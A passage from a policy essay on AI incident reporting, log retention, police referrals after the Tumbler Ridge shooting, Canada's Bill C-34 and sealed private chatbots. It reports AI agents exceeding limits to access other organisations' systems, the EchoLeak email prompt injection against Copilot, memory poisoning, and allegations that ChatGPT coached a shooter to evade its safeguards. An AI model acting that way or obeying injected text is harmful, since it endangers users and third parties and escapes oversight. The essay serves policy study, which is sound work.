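| Number of users affected; whether the operator was a professional; remedies | No | No |
| "Initial reporter": name, email, phone number and address | No | Yes |
| Preliminary findings, action taken, further investigation planned | Perhaps | No |
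| Root causes, or why the incident was not reportable after all | Usually | No |
| Whether the provider has reviewed its risk assessment | No | No |
| General comments | No | No |

The form does not define "initial reporter", but if a user or a relative complained to the company, their name and home address would presumably go in that field. A regulator may want to speak to that person, but could do so just as easily if the company kept the contact details and passed on a request. The Commission could therefore remove the field from the first report with little loss.

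The Commission published a separate form for general-purpose models on 4 November 2025, and Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* describes the form's fields as matching the information required by the code. Of the nine items the code lists, the dates, the model involved, the company's response, and any action it recommends to the authorities can be reported without content or identity. A fifth item is a description of the material that shows the model's involvement. The company can meet this requirement by stating that it has a log, without attaching the log.

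The report must also describe the harm and "the victim or affected group", but it need not name the victim, since "one adult user" describes a victim. Patterns seen in monitoring, including near misses, can be reported as totals.

The two remaining items, the chain of events that led to the incident and a root-cause analysis, are harder to separate from the conversation. The analysis has to describe the model's outputs and the factors behind them, "including the inputs used". For a chatbot, the inputs are largely what the user typed. A company can paraphrase them, but a reader then has to trust the paraphrase.

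Companies have some reason to paraphrase in their own favour. The high-risk form states that submitting it is not an admission that the system caused the incident. Act legal reports that the Commission takes the same position on general-purpose models, but adds that it remains to be seen whether this will hold in practice. The doubt is reasonable, because the European Commission's draft guidance lists both accountability and early warning as aims of Article 73. Article 73 is therefore one of the dual-purpose schemes that Wei and Heim consider rare and difficult. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that EU aviation law combines a duty to report with lenient treatment of the reporter, but the AI Act has not adopted this combination.

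### Incidents without a user

Some of the most serious incidents involve no customer. Pustozerova and colleagues mention recent cases at OpenAI and Anthropic in which AI agents (systems that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks) went beyond their intended limits and gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. These cases happened during the companies' own tests. The record of such a test consists of staff instructions, the agent's actions and its traffic with the systems it entered.

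Several of the legal definitions fit this kind of event better than they fit a harmful chat. The code sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, including cases where a model copies its own weights out of secure storage. California's category for deceptive models can also apply, unless the deception happens in a test designed to provoke it. User privacy is no reason to withhold the record of these incidents, because any secrets in it belong to the companies or to the organisations whose systems the agent entered.

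### What investigators want to see

A report that meets the legal minimum may still contain too little to explain the incident. Ezell and colleagues sort the causes of an agent's failure into three groups. System factors come from how the developer built the agent, such as its training or standing instructions. Contextual factors come from the task, the tools and the information the agent encountered. "Cognitive errors" are failures to notice, understand, decide or act correctly, though the term doesn't imply that the agent thinks as a person does.

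They then match each kind of evidence to the causes it could reveal. The user's messages mainly help identify contextual factors. The model's answers, actions and reasoning traces (the working text that many models produce before they answer) can help identify causes in all three groups. Identifying system factors also requires records that contain no conversation, such as a log of changes to each version of the model. An investigator who had only the chat would therefore miss a good deal. Investigators could still learn a lot from the other records without seeing the user's messages, but the model's reasoning and answers can reveal what the user wrote.

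Reasoning traces sometimes record a false assumption or a plan to cheat, but Ezell and colleagues acknowledge that they do not always reflect how the model reached its answer. To find out, an investigator may have to run the incident again, which requires the complete inputs, the same version of the model and the same settings, such as the degree of randomness in its answers. A summary of the chat is not enough, because a small change in wording can change what a model does.

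Ezell and colleagues use a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot called EchoLeak to show what public accounts leave out. An attacker could send an email containing hidden instructions, and Copilot would reveal confidential information without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw after researchers reported it. But the public notices do not explain how or why Copilot followed the email's instructions, so outsiders cannot judge how well the fix works. To do that, they would need the email, the intermediate prompts, Copilot's reasoning and output, and documentation of its defences before and after the fix. In a real attack, these records would include an employee's inbox and messages from people who had never used Copilot.

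Pustozerova and colleagues ask for even more. They combined the views of 23 experts on what to record when someone attacks an AI agent. Their list includes every message between the agent and the user, all of the agent's reasoning, everything it read from or wrote to memory or other data, and each tool it used, with the exact request and response. It also includes messages between agents and the authentication tokens that gave the agent access to accounts.

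Regulators have good reasons to want all of this. An attacker may plant a false instruction in an agent's memory weeks before it has any effect, and the text that misled the agent may disappear once the task ends. But memory can also contain details from unrelated conversations, and an authentication token can work like a password, so no regulator should receive one that is still valid.

Pustozerova and colleagues recognise the problem, and they distinguish between what a company should log and what it should disclose. They suggest giving different readers different amounts of detail. They also warn that an attacker could cause an incident on purpose so that the report would expose a company's secrets. For standard reports they favour broad categories over narrative text, because a narrative is more likely to identify someone. That would protect users, but it conflicts with the Commission's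 form, where the description of what went wrong is a narrative. It would also bring back the problem with the two car crashes, unless the categories were fine enough to tell them apart.

Ezell and colleagues propose a more workable division, in which the company reports a redacted log, or only its non-sensitive parts, and keeps the full version in case an investigator asks for it. They want the full version to include timestamps, location data and anonymised codes for the user and the session. It would not need the user's name, although the location and the text itself may reveal it.

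### How long to keep the logs

This division works only if the full log still exists when the investigator asks for it. But under the GDPR's principle of data minimisation, an organisation should hold no more personal data than it needs for a stated purpose. Almost no conversations become evidence of an incident, yet to be sure of having the few that do, OpenAI would have to keep every user's chats, including those that users had asked it to delete.

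The AI Act requires automatic logging for high-risk systems, with logs kept for at least six months (Articles 12, 19 and 26(6)). Pustozerova and colleagues object that the rule doesn't specifically require logs of tool calls, changes to memory or tasks passed from one agent to another. They add that six months may be too short to catch an attack that builds up slowly. The Omnibus also postponed the chapter on high-risk systems, which includes this rule, and the rule won't cover an ordinary chatbot even when it applies. For now, a company could have to report a failure in a high-risk system before it has any duty to keep the logs that would explain it.

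The code requires companies to keep their documentation of a serious incident for at least five years, subject to other EU law. This requirement is easier to reconcile with data minimisation because it covers a small number of files kept for a clear purpose. But it applies only once the company has identified an incident. It also means the company may store the conversation of a user harmed by a chatbot for much longer than other users' conversations.

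The remaining question is how long to keep logs before anyone complains. Ezell and colleagues would keep full logs for a short default period, citing Anthropic's 30 days as an example, and extend it if an investigation is needed. They would allow longer periods for riskier uses, such as agents that help with financial decisions or can make purchases from a user's account. That seems the best compromise, though a company would have to monitor what people are doing to know which uses are risky. It also doesn't cover business customers whose contracts prevent the company from storing anything. Ezell and colleagues accept that a full investigation may then be impossible, and suggest restricting who can get such contracts.

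Once a company knows of an incident, it should stop deleting the relevant records. Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes. The European Commission's draft guidance lists changes to log files among the things to consider, so a routine deletion after the company had learned of the harm would be hard to defend.

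### A dosing error, reported

Suppose a doctor prescribes a man in Lyon methotrexate for his arthritis, to be taken once a week. The man gives a general-purpose chatbot a list of his medicines and asks for a daily schedule. The schedule it writes lists methotrexate for every day. He follows it for nine days and ends up in hospital, where doctors find that his bone marrow has stopped making enough blood cells. His daughter complains to the chatbot company and sends screenshots.

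The company developed both the chatbot and the model, which counts as having systemic risk, so Article 55 applies. The code covers "serious harm to a person's health". The draft guidance on high-risk systems counts a condition that requires a hospital stay, and the code's phrase presumably has the same meaning. The company has 15 days from learning that its model was involved. Following the code's nine items, the smallest adequate report might read:

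1. Dates: 5 to 14 October 2026.
2. Harm and victim: one adult user, in hospital with bone-marrow suppression.
3. Chain of events: the user asked for a schedule of prescribed medicines. The model listed a weekly medicine, methotrexate, as daily. The user followed the schedule for nine days.
4. Model: name and version.
5. Material available: the conversation log, and screenshots from a relative.
6. Response: we have preserved the log and are testing how the model handles weekly medicines.
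7. Recommendations to authorities: none.
8. Root cause: the user's list gave the correct interval. The model dropped it when it wrote the schedule. Our medical filter checks the size of a dose but not how often the user takes it.
9. Related patterns: we found 14 other schedules with the same error and no known harm.

The first seven items make up the initial report, and the last two can wait for the final one. The report doesn't give the man's name, age or city, or quote anything he typed, but it is still useful. Another company could test its own chatbot for the same mistake that afternoon, and a regulator could ask why the filter ignored frequency. The ninth item may be the most valuable, because it shows that this was not an isolated event. But the company had to search other users' conversations about their medicines to find those 14 schedules, and the report doesn't show that loss of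 privacy.

If Article 73 had covered the same failure, the form would have had a space for the initial reporter's name and address. The company would probably have entered the daughter's, and anyone who read the form could have worked out who her father was.

An investigator still could not check the eighth item, because the company wrote it and it depends entirely on the company's claim about what the man typed. If his list had said "daily" by mistake, the company could blame him. That could even take the incident outside the duty to report under Article 73, since the draft guidance excludes harm due to users' unexpected errors. Only the log, or a complete set of screenshots, can show what he typed.

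The investigator would also want to know whether the chatbot had warned him to check with a pharmacist, and whether it had taken an old schedule from its memory of an earlier chat. She would need the full conversation and the chatbot's standing instructions and settings to run the conversation again. She would need his age, his kidney function and the other medicines on his list to decide whether the schedule caused the illness. A privacy filter might well remove some of those details, because together they could identify him.

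She could do most of this without learning his name. The company could give her the log with his account details removed, and she would have a duty not to pass it on. She would need his cooperation to get the hospital records, but the company could forward her request and let him decide.

None of this would help if the log no longer existed. If the man had deleted the chat in embarrassment and his daughter had complained six weeks later, the company might have had only her screenshots. It could have said so under the fifth item, admitted under the eighth that it didn't know the cause, and still complied with the code, which requires a company to report only what it knows.

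## The case for reporting dangerous users to the police

A company can report a dosing error without naming the patient, but a warning that someone may be planning a shooting is almost useless without a name. Supporters of user referrals therefore have to defend a private company telling the police, without a court order, what a particular person typed. Supporters of incident reporting can mostly avoid this problem. Much of the current argument for user referrals comes from one case in British Columbia.

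### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated systems flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar for what a later lawsuit calls "gun violence activity and planning". Employees debated whether to tell the police, according to Mother Jones (2026). OpenAI's leaders decided the case did not meet its threshold, a "credible and imminent" risk of physical harm. OpenAI banned the account but did not contact the police.

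The plaintiffs and OpenAI dispute who made that decision. Seven lawsuits filed in April 2026 alleged that a safety team had urged management to notify the authorities, according to NPR's *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT* (2026). People who had been at the school filed thirty more complaints in September. These complaints blame OpenAI's public relations officials, including its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, for overruling the safety team, according to Bond's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). OpenAI's chief strategy officer called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved.

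Van Rootselaar opened a second account after the ban. OpenAI has a system for spotting banned users who return, but it missed her. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote in a letter to Canada's AI minister that the company found the second account only after the shooter's name became public.

On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then killed five students and a teacher at the secondary school in Tumbler Ridge before killing herself. About two dozen other people were injured. OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) two days later.

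O'Leary's letter, sent that same month, described new criteria for referrals. OpenAI now accepts that a user may pose an imminent risk without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack, and mental health and behavioural experts help it with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that under the new criteria the company would refer the account it had banned in June 2025. She also wrote that some of this work was done several months before the letter, so if OpenAI had reviewed its old cases then, it might have referred this one to the police in time. In March the minister, Evan Solomon, asked OpenAI to reassess every message it had flagged in the past year, according to *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026). By April Canada's AI Safety Institute had access to the company's protocols and was preparing a report on them, according to *Minister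 says AI safety institute now looking at OpenAI protocols* (meadowlakeNOW, 2026).

Until September, the public argument was almost entirely about what OpenAI had known. Then Mother Jones published what it said were details of Van Rootselaar's conversations with ChatGPT. The chatbot had allegedly described how effective a shotgun would be in a classroom and advised her to get around its safeguards by presenting violent scenarios as fiction. The Canadian Press (2026), in *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general*, pointed out that the article does not describe its sources. Follman (2026), in *How ChatGPT Advised the Tumbler Ridge Shooter*, quoted the chatbot as advising, "You can still be twisted." Joveski (2026), in *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons*, described a November report alleging that ChatGPT had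 also helped her with accessories for 3D-printed weapons.

If these accounts are accurate, OpenAI could have reported both a dangerous user and a model that was coaching her in June 2025 or soon after. The model's behavior would have called for a system report. British Columbia's attorney general responded to the September article by asking for changes to the Criminal Code to hold AI companies accountable. The federal justice minister's office replied that the law already applies to them, according to The Canadian Press' *Parliament to address AI safety* (2026).

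### Why supporters want a legal duty

Nobody can know whether a referral would have prevented the killings. The police had already gone to Van Rootselaar's home in 2023, after she started a fire while on hallucinogenic mushrooms. At one point they took guns from the house and later returned them, though she did not use those guns in the attack. She had also been hospitalized involuntarily.

This history is the main reason to doubt that another report would have mattered, but it also supports making one. The police knew about the guns and the hospital, and OpenAI knew she was writing about gun violence. Either set of facts alone was easier to dismiss than the two together. Threat assessment, the branch of policing and psychiatry that tries to prevent targeted attacks, works largely by combining such information. Mother Jones notes that many mass shootings followed a failure to share it.

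A chatbot provider often has evidence that nobody else has. Friends and strangers can report an alarming post on social media, but normally only the company can see a ChatGPT conversation. The company also has reasons to do as little as possible. Banning an account is easy and ends the company's involvement, while a referral may upset an innocent family and generate bad publicity. A source in Canadian law enforcement told Mother Jones that the ban looked like an attempt to limit corporate risk: "Better to cut ties and have the person go use some alternative chatbot." Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, argues for mandatory reporting because, he told Bond, the only people now examining the safety systems are those who make money from them.

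The old threshold required an imminent threat, but people can take a long time to prepare an attack. In a sense OpenAI's leaders applied the threshold correctly, since the attack was still eight months away. A boy in Finland used ChatGPT for nearly four months before stabbing three girls at his school, according to Mother Jones. In the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, the alleged gunman asked ChatGPT how to release the safety on a shotgun three minutes before he opened fire. The danger was certainly imminent by then, but no reviewer could have got the police there in time. The useful time for a referral was earlier, when he was asking what happens to school shooters in court and when the student union would be busiest.

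OpenAI has since become more willing to refer users. It made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). Rijo points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) that the company gave no earlier figure for comparison. OpenAI plans to publish regular reports from early 2027. There is still a case for a law, because OpenAI can tighten or relax its policy whenever it likes, and the threat assessors who spoke to Mother Jones had also seen urgent cases involving other companies' chatbots.

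### What American law requires and allows

American providers that learn of apparent child sexual abuse material on their services must already report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. OpenAI made 126,597 of these reports in the first half of 2026, covering 126,226 pieces of content. That was about 300 times the rate of its referrals for violence in the following quarter.

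The duty to report child sexual abuse material works partly because it is limited. Providers must report what they know about, but they don't have to search for it. If the law compelled them to search, a court might treat the company as a government agent and exclude evidence it gathered without a warrant. The material is also relatively easy to identify, because software can match an uploaded image against a list of known ones. Possessing the image is itself a crime, whereas a company that reports a possible attacker is predicting something that has not happened.

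American law allows providers to report threats of violence but imposes no general duty to do so. The Stored Communications Act restricts what online services may disclose about their users' communications, with an exception when a provider believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay. This exception fits a reporting threshold of imminent harm fairly well. A company that reported vague plans for the distant future would have a weaker claim to it, so a legislature that wants earlier reports should probably give providers clear permission to make them.

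In a Florida case, a voluntary referral worked roughly as supporters hope. In the spring of 2026, a 25-year-old man whose girlfriend had left him told ChatGPT that he would kill her by the end of the month. OpenAI reported him to the FBI, according to IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), which cites *USA Today*. In May, federal agents passed two months of his messages to the local sheriff's office. Deputies visited the woman, who had saved screenshots of his threatening texts to her, and arrested him that month. In August he pleaded guilty to three felony charges in return for eight years' probation. He must wear an ankle monitor for the first two years, according to AppSo's *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026).

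The woman's evidence mattered because it came from outside the chat and let the police tell whether the man was stalking someone or only writing about it. The file they received contained his messages but none of ChatGPT's replies. That may have been enough for the arrest, and it kept the disclosure smaller. But the file couldn't show whether ChatGPT had calmed him down or encouraged him.

### *Tarasoff* and the duty to warn

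Therapists have faced a similar choice for fifty years. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at the University of California, Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. He did not name her, but the psychologist could easily have worked out that he meant Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain Poddar. They questioned him, thought he was rational, and let him go after he promised to stay away from her. He killed her two months later, and her parents sued.

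In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that therapists have a duty to protect the intended victim of a dangerous patient. The duty arises when a therapist determines, or by the standards of the profession should have determined, that the patient presents a serious danger of violence to someone else. Depending on the circumstances, the therapist may have to warn the victim, tell the police or take other steps. Most American states have since adopted some version of the rule. Some require therapists to act, while others only protect those who choose to.

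People often cite *Tarasoff* as a precedent for a duty on AI companies, but it fits them imperfectly. The court relied on the relationship between therapist and patient and on the therapist's professional skill in judging danger, whereas a reviewer at OpenAI has never met the user. Many states limit the duty to cases with an identifiable victim, and a user who fantasises about shooting people at a school may not name anyone. The case also counts against relying on the police alone. The psychologist had told them about the danger, but nobody warned Tarasoff, and she was killed. An AI company usually cannot warn a victim itself, so it depends on the police to do so, as the deputies in Florida did.

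There is some evidence that duties to warn do harm. In *Doing Their Duty* (2014), the economist Griffin Edwards compared homicide rates across American states, which adopted different kinds of duty-to-warn law at different times. He controlled for permanent differences between states and for nationwide changes, and estimated that laws requiring therapists to warn increased homicides by about 5%. The suggested explanation is that violent patients avoid therapy or say less in it, and that therapists avoid taking on such patients or asking them about violence.

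The estimate deserves caution. If such laws applied nationwide in a year with 20,000 homicides, a 5% increase would mean about a thousand extra deaths, which is a lot to attribute to changes in how therapists and patients behave. Edwards measured all homicides, since the data do not show which killers were patients or had avoided becoming patients. The method also cannot fully rule out that states passed their laws while violence was rising for some other reason. The study is even weaker evidence about chatbots, because people who stop confiding in ChatGPT do not lose treatment as a therapist's patients would. They may lose a source of comfort or, if the reports about Tumbler Ridge are right, a source of encouragement. Still, the study is a good reason not to assume that a duty to report must save lives on balance.

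### A thousand people in a billion

Planned violence is so rare that even a very accurate detector will mostly flag the wrong people. Suppose a chatbot has a billion users and 1,000 of them are planning violence. A classifier catches 90% of those 1,000 and wrongly flags only 0.01% of everyone else:

- Real cases flagged: 1,000 × 0.9 = 900
- Other users flagged: 999,999,000 × 0.0001 ≈ 100,000
- Share of flagged accounts that are real cases: 900 ÷ 100,900 ≈ 0.9%

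In this invented example, the classifier wrongly flags only one innocent user in 10,000, but there are almost a million innocent users for every real case. For half of the flagged accounts to be real cases, it could wrongly flag only about one innocent user in 1.1 million. OpenAI has not published the actual figures.

If the company sent every flagged account to the police, about 111 innocent people would come under suspicion for each real planner. Human review can greatly reduce that number, depending on which accounts the reviewers choose to report. Suppose careful reviewers report 90% of the real cases they see and 1% of the others. Reviewers who fear a lawsuit over a missed case might report 99% of the real cases and 10% of the others.

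| What reaches the police | Real cases | Innocent users | Share that is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every flagged account | 900 | 100,000 | 0.9% |
| Accounts passed on by careful reviewers | 810 | 1,000 | 45% |
| Accounts passed on by reviewers who fear liability | 891 | 10,000 | 8% |

Careful review turns a nearly useless list into one that the police could follow up. It also discards 90 real cases, on top of the 100 that the classifier missed. The frightened reviewers catch 81 of those 90, but they also report 9,000 more innocent people. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how the police respond. A discreet check of police records does an innocent person little harm, but sending armed officers to the door of someone in a mental health crisis could do a great deal.

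The number of reviewers is not the main obstacle in this example. Reviewing 100,900 accounts at half an hour each would take about 50,000 hours, or a year of full-time work for roughly 28 people. Real workloads may be much heavier. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing messages it has to read.

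A harder problem is that reviewers read the same words that misled the classifier. Some will also mistake a novelist's murder plot for a real plan, so a 1% error rate may be optimistic. The police can do better because they have other information, such as whether the user owns a gun or has repeatedly threatened an ex-girlfriend.

### Objections from Canada

The law professor Robert Diab's main objection to a legal duty to report is that AI companies lack context. In *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?*, he argues that they see "fragments of language" from people who may be writing crime novels, playing games or venting. Health professionals find it hard to predict violence even when they know a patient's history. Canadian law requires doctors to report suspected child abuse, banks to report suspicious transactions and internet providers to report child pornography,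 but Diab thinks they are better placed than AI companies to recognise what they have found.

This is a strong objection to asking a company to decide who is dangerous, but a weaker one to asking it to report what it has seen to someone who can find out more. The police had the missing context, and they could not connect it to conversations they didn't know about.

Diab also expects companies to over-report to protect themselves, which would leave the police with many ambiguous referrals. The last row of the table suggests he is right to worry. A legislature could give reviewers less reason to report everyone by penalising a company only for ignoring its own reviewers' finding of serious danger, and not for every mistaken judgment. Such a rule would have covered Tumbler Ridge if, as the lawsuits allege, the safety team recommended a referral. But a company could avoid the duty by employing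 few reviewers or by telling them not to reach conclusions.

Some people have proposed sending referrals to an independent body, whose trained threat assessors would decide what the police should see. Canada's financial intelligence agency does something similar with banks' reports of suspicious transactions. Diab accepts that such a body could reduce over-reporting, but objects that it would still depend on companies continually scanning private conversations. It would, but OpenAI already scans them to enforce its own rules, so the new intrusion would be the disclosure. A specialist body seems clearly better on that point than reporting directly to the police, because it could dismiss the novelist's case without creating a police record.

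In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, Michael Geist, a Canadian specialist in internet law, worries more about the scanning itself. He distinguishes between regulating what a chatbot tells people and requiring a company to monitor what people tell it. He fears that required monitoring would spread to email, text messages and everything else that passes through a technology company, and that a low threshold for reporting would expose innocent users to police investigations "or worse". He proposes that companies disclose their standards for escalating a case and publish yearly totals of what they report. If those standards proved too strict, the government could develop uniform ones.

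Transparency would help, but OpenAI published its threshold in August 2025, six months before the attack, and this led to no public demand to change it. Outsiders had no idea how the company applied it. Yearly totals would only partly fix that. A total of 200 referrals could reflect excellent or terrible judgment, so outsiders would also need to know how many cases the reviewers considered and how many referrals turned out to be justified.

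Both authors still worry about ordinary users. Diab expects people who work through difficult emotions with a chatbot to stop if they think anything they type could lead to a police report. Someone planning an attack has even more reason to stop, and can switch to a model that runs on their own computer. Publicity about referrals could therefore make detection worse while also reducing other users' privacy to some extent. This effect is as hard to measure as the loss of candour that supporters of a privilege fear, but the risk is a good argument for keeping the reporting threshold high and telling users plainly what it is.

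### What Bill C-34 would require

The Canadian government introduced Bill C-34, the *Safe Social Media Act* (Parliament of Canada, 2026), four months after the shooting. It would create a Digital Safety Commission and give the operators of large chatbots a "duty to act responsibly". The bill covers public chatbots that can simulate a sustained human-like relationship, once they pass a user threshold that the government has yet to set. The government could also designate smaller chatbots that pose a significant risk.

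Most of the chatbot provisions concern the system's behaviour:

- Operators must take adequate measures against the risk that the chatbot will communicate harmful content, which includes content that incites violence (section 49).
- If a user expresses suicidal thoughts or an intention to self-harm or to cause death or serious injury, the chatbot must immediately interrupt the conversation and direct the user to a crisis service where a human being is available (section 51).
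- Operators must reduce the risk that the chatbot will pose as a human or a licensed professional, foster emotional attachment by manipulation in a way that may cut users off from other people or from reality, or encourage suicide or violence (section 53).
- Users must have a way to flag failures and a person to contact about them (sections 56 and 57).

Section 17 requires the Commission to issue guidelines on when an operator "should notify" the RCMP, what information to give and how. They would cover content that gives "reasonable grounds to suspect" a risk that someone will kill or seriously injure another person. This wording doesn't mention imminence, so the guidelines could recommend referrals much earlier than under OpenAI's old threshold. It also leaves out people who are a danger only to themselves.

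Section 58 requires each operator to submit a digital safety plan to the Commission. The plan must set out the operator's criteria for notifying the police, "if any", along with the number of notifications, the agencies that received them and the circumstances. It must contain no personal information, and the published version must omit the circumstances. This is close to what Geist proposed, except that the Commission would see more than the public.

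The bill therefore doesn't require anyone to report a dangerous user. The words "if any" allow an operator to have no criteria at all. Operators meet the duty to act responsibly by complying with sections 49 to 57 and with certain orders about researchers' access to data, and the duty doesn't cover the police guidelines. Section 12 also provides that operators need not search proactively for harmful content, as under the American rule on child abuse material. Section 17 and the chatbot provisions don't settle whether a user will ever learn of a referral, or how long the police may keep one that leads to no further action. The Commission could address some of these questions in its guidelines, since section 18 requires it to consider privacy rights.

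The bill also treats private conversations inconsistently. Section 11 exempts private messages on social media from the operators' duties, but not conversations with a chatbot. Parliament would therefore stop short of the general monitoring that Geist fears, but would give a message to ChatGPT less protection than the same message to a friend. One possible defense is that the company itself produces ChatGPT's side of the conversation. This defense supports the duties about what the chatbot may say better than it supports the police guidelines, which concern what the user says.

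If the bill had been in force in June 2025, ChatGPT would have had to interrupt Van Rootselaar once she expressed an intention to kill, though perhaps not if she had presented it as fiction. The guidelines might well have advised OpenAI to call the RCMP, but the company could still have decided not to. Parliament could make referral mandatory in such cases without requiring new surveillance. It could keep section 12 and require a referral, preferably to threat assessors at the Commission, only when an operator's own reviewers conclude that someone poses a serious danger to others.

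As of 5 December 2026, the bill is before the heritage committee of the House of Commons, with one day of public testimony left. *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (MediaPolicy.ca, 2026) reports that the committee will turn to amendments in the new year, and predicts that the main fights will be over a ban on social media accounts for under-16s and the definition of hate speech. The government has a majority, so the bill will probably pass. The government would still have to set up the Commission, which would take 12 to 18 months or more by its own estimates, according to an opposition MP quoted in Geist's *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (2026). Operators may therefore not have the police guidelines until 2028.

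## The case for chatbots whose provider cannot read the conversation

A company that cannot read what its users type cannot apply guidelines on when to call the police. Since May 2026, Meta has offered a chatbot whose conversations it cannot read. Supporters of such chatbots point out that privileges, privacy policies and data protection laws all leave the provider with a readable record and then restrict what people may do with it. Someone can later relax, override or break those restrictions, so supporters would rather the provider had no readable record.

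### How promises give way

*You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (Christakis, 2026), a study by a law professor, lists theft by hackers, police referrals, government demands and lawsuits among the ways a stored conversation can reach outsiders. A provider can promise not to make referrals, but it has much less control over the rest. In December 2025, a federal court in Manhattan ordered OpenAI to give 20 million ChatGPT conversations to the lawyers opposing it in a copyright case. Within three months, the demand had grown by another 108 million. The chats were de-identified, but most came from people with no connection to the dispute.

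Christakis also warns of "reverse-prompt" warrants, in which the police would ask a provider to identify everyone who had typed a particular question. This is possible only if the provider has a searchable archive of everyone's chats.

According to the International Center for Law and Economics' *AI Privilege*, a court generally cannot make a company produce what the company cannot access. The centre adds that verifiable limits on access could also strengthen the case for narrow legal protection. In *Heppner*, Judge Rakoff refused the privilege for three reasons, one of which was that Anthropic was free to pass chats to third parties. That reason could hardly have applied to a chat Anthropic was unable to read, but the other two still would have.

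### How a sealed chatbot works

Ordinary encryption protects a message on its way to a server. The server then has to decrypt it so that the model can answer, and at that point the people who run the server can read it. Confidential computing uses a processor that walls off part of its own memory, so that even the server's administrators can't see inside. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), a technical paper that the company last revised in October 2026, explains how this works for a chatbot:

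1. The phone obtains a credential showing that it runs the genuine WhatsApp app, but not whose phone it is. It contacts Meta through a relay operated by another company, Fastly, which removes the phone's IP address. Meta therefore chooses a server without knowing who is asking.
2. The server proves which software it is running, a step called attestation. When the server starts, its AMD processor computes a digital fingerprint of the software and signs it with a key derived from a secret built into the chip. The phone checks that the signature comes from a genuine AMD chip and that the fingerprint appears in a log kept by Cloudflare, a third company. If either check fails, the phone sends nothing.
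3. The phone and the server agree on a temporary key that no other machine has, and the phone encrypts the message with it.
4. The server decrypts the message inside the walled-off memory and passes it to the language model and to any safety classifiers. Meta hides even the amount of data going to the classifiers, because it might reveal what they had decided.
5. The server encrypts the reply, sends it back and keeps no copy of the exchange. It has no memory of earlier messages, so the phone resends the conversation each time.

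Attestation makes this more than a promise. Meta could write new software that saved every chat, but it would have a different fingerprint, which Meta would have to enter in Cloudflare's log or users' phones would refuse to connect. Researchers can inspect the programs behind the fingerprints, so they would have a chance to notice the change. However, Meta keeps the models and their standing instructions private. Outsiders can check that the system doesn't record conversations, but they can't see what Meta has told the chatbot to do, which an incident investigator would want to know.

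The protection has limits. Meta acknowledges that researchers have sometimes defeated this type of hardware by attacking it from the host machine, and that the NVIDIA chips it uses do not encrypt their own memory. The design also doesn't try to withstand collusion with the chip makers. NCC Group (2025) noted in a review commissioned by Meta that the design depends on the outside companies as well. Another security firm, Trail of Bits (2025), found 28 issues, eight of high severity. One was that the phone could not be sure an attestation was recent. In the current design, the phone sends a random number that the server must include in its attestation, so no one can reuse an old attestation.

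Some text also leaves the sealed system by design. If a question needs current information, the model may write a search query of up to 100 characters, which goes to Meta unencrypted and then to a search engine. Meta doesn't attach the user's identity, and users can turn searching off, but a query that names a rare disease and a small town could still identify someone.

### From Apple's servers to Incognito Chat

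Apple introduced a similar system, Private Cloud Compute, in 2024. It uses servers with Apple's own chips to run AI tasks that are too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. The device checks the server's software against a public log before sending anything. Apple's staff cannot log in to the server, which deletes the data after replying. Christakis cites Apple's and Meta's systems as evidence that this kind of privacy already works for ordinary consumers.

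Meta first used its version to summarise WhatsApp messages and suggest wording. *Introducing a Completely Private Way to Chat With AI* describes Incognito Chat, which extends the system to open-ended conversations with Meta AI. Incognito Chat matters more for incident reporting than the earlier features, because the lawsuits over suicides and delusions concern long conversations. Meta doesn't save the chats, and by default they disappear from the user's screen too. Quartz (2026) reported that the mode handled only text at launch. WhatsApp can see that someone has opened the mode but not what they write, according to ChatAI's *WhatsApp’s New Incognito Chat Lets Users Talk to AI Privately* (2026).

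Two months before Incognito Chat launched, Christakis had proposed a "Sealed Mode" for sensitive subjects such as health. A provider would label it clearly, show no advertising in it, and not train on the conversations. It would also keep any personalisation separate from the rest of the account, limit how long it stored chats, and use cryptography to restrict its own access. Christakis and Swire (2026), in *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats*, treat Incognito Chat as a mass-market version of this idea.

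Meta has gone further than the proposal. Christakis asked for "minimised" human review and wanted to preserve safety monitoring, whereas Incognito Chat allows no review and covers any subject. A provider that followed his proposal could keep a chat for a few days and let a small team examine serious failures, but it would also have a record that a court could demand.

### What can still get out

Safety filters work inside sealed hardware, so a sealed chatbot could, without alerting anyone, direct a suicidal user to a crisis service, as Canada's Bill C-34 would require. Will Cathcart, the head of WhatsApp, said that Meta AI would err on the side of refusing requests that might be harmful or illegal, according to a BBC report republished by MyJoyOnline. That caution is a drawback, since people presumably choose a private mode to ask about things like overdoses and affairs.

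The larger problem is that nobody can find the filters' mistakes by comparing their decisions with real conversations, as the staff of an ordinary chatbot can. The provider can only test the filters on invented conversations and hope that real users behave similarly.

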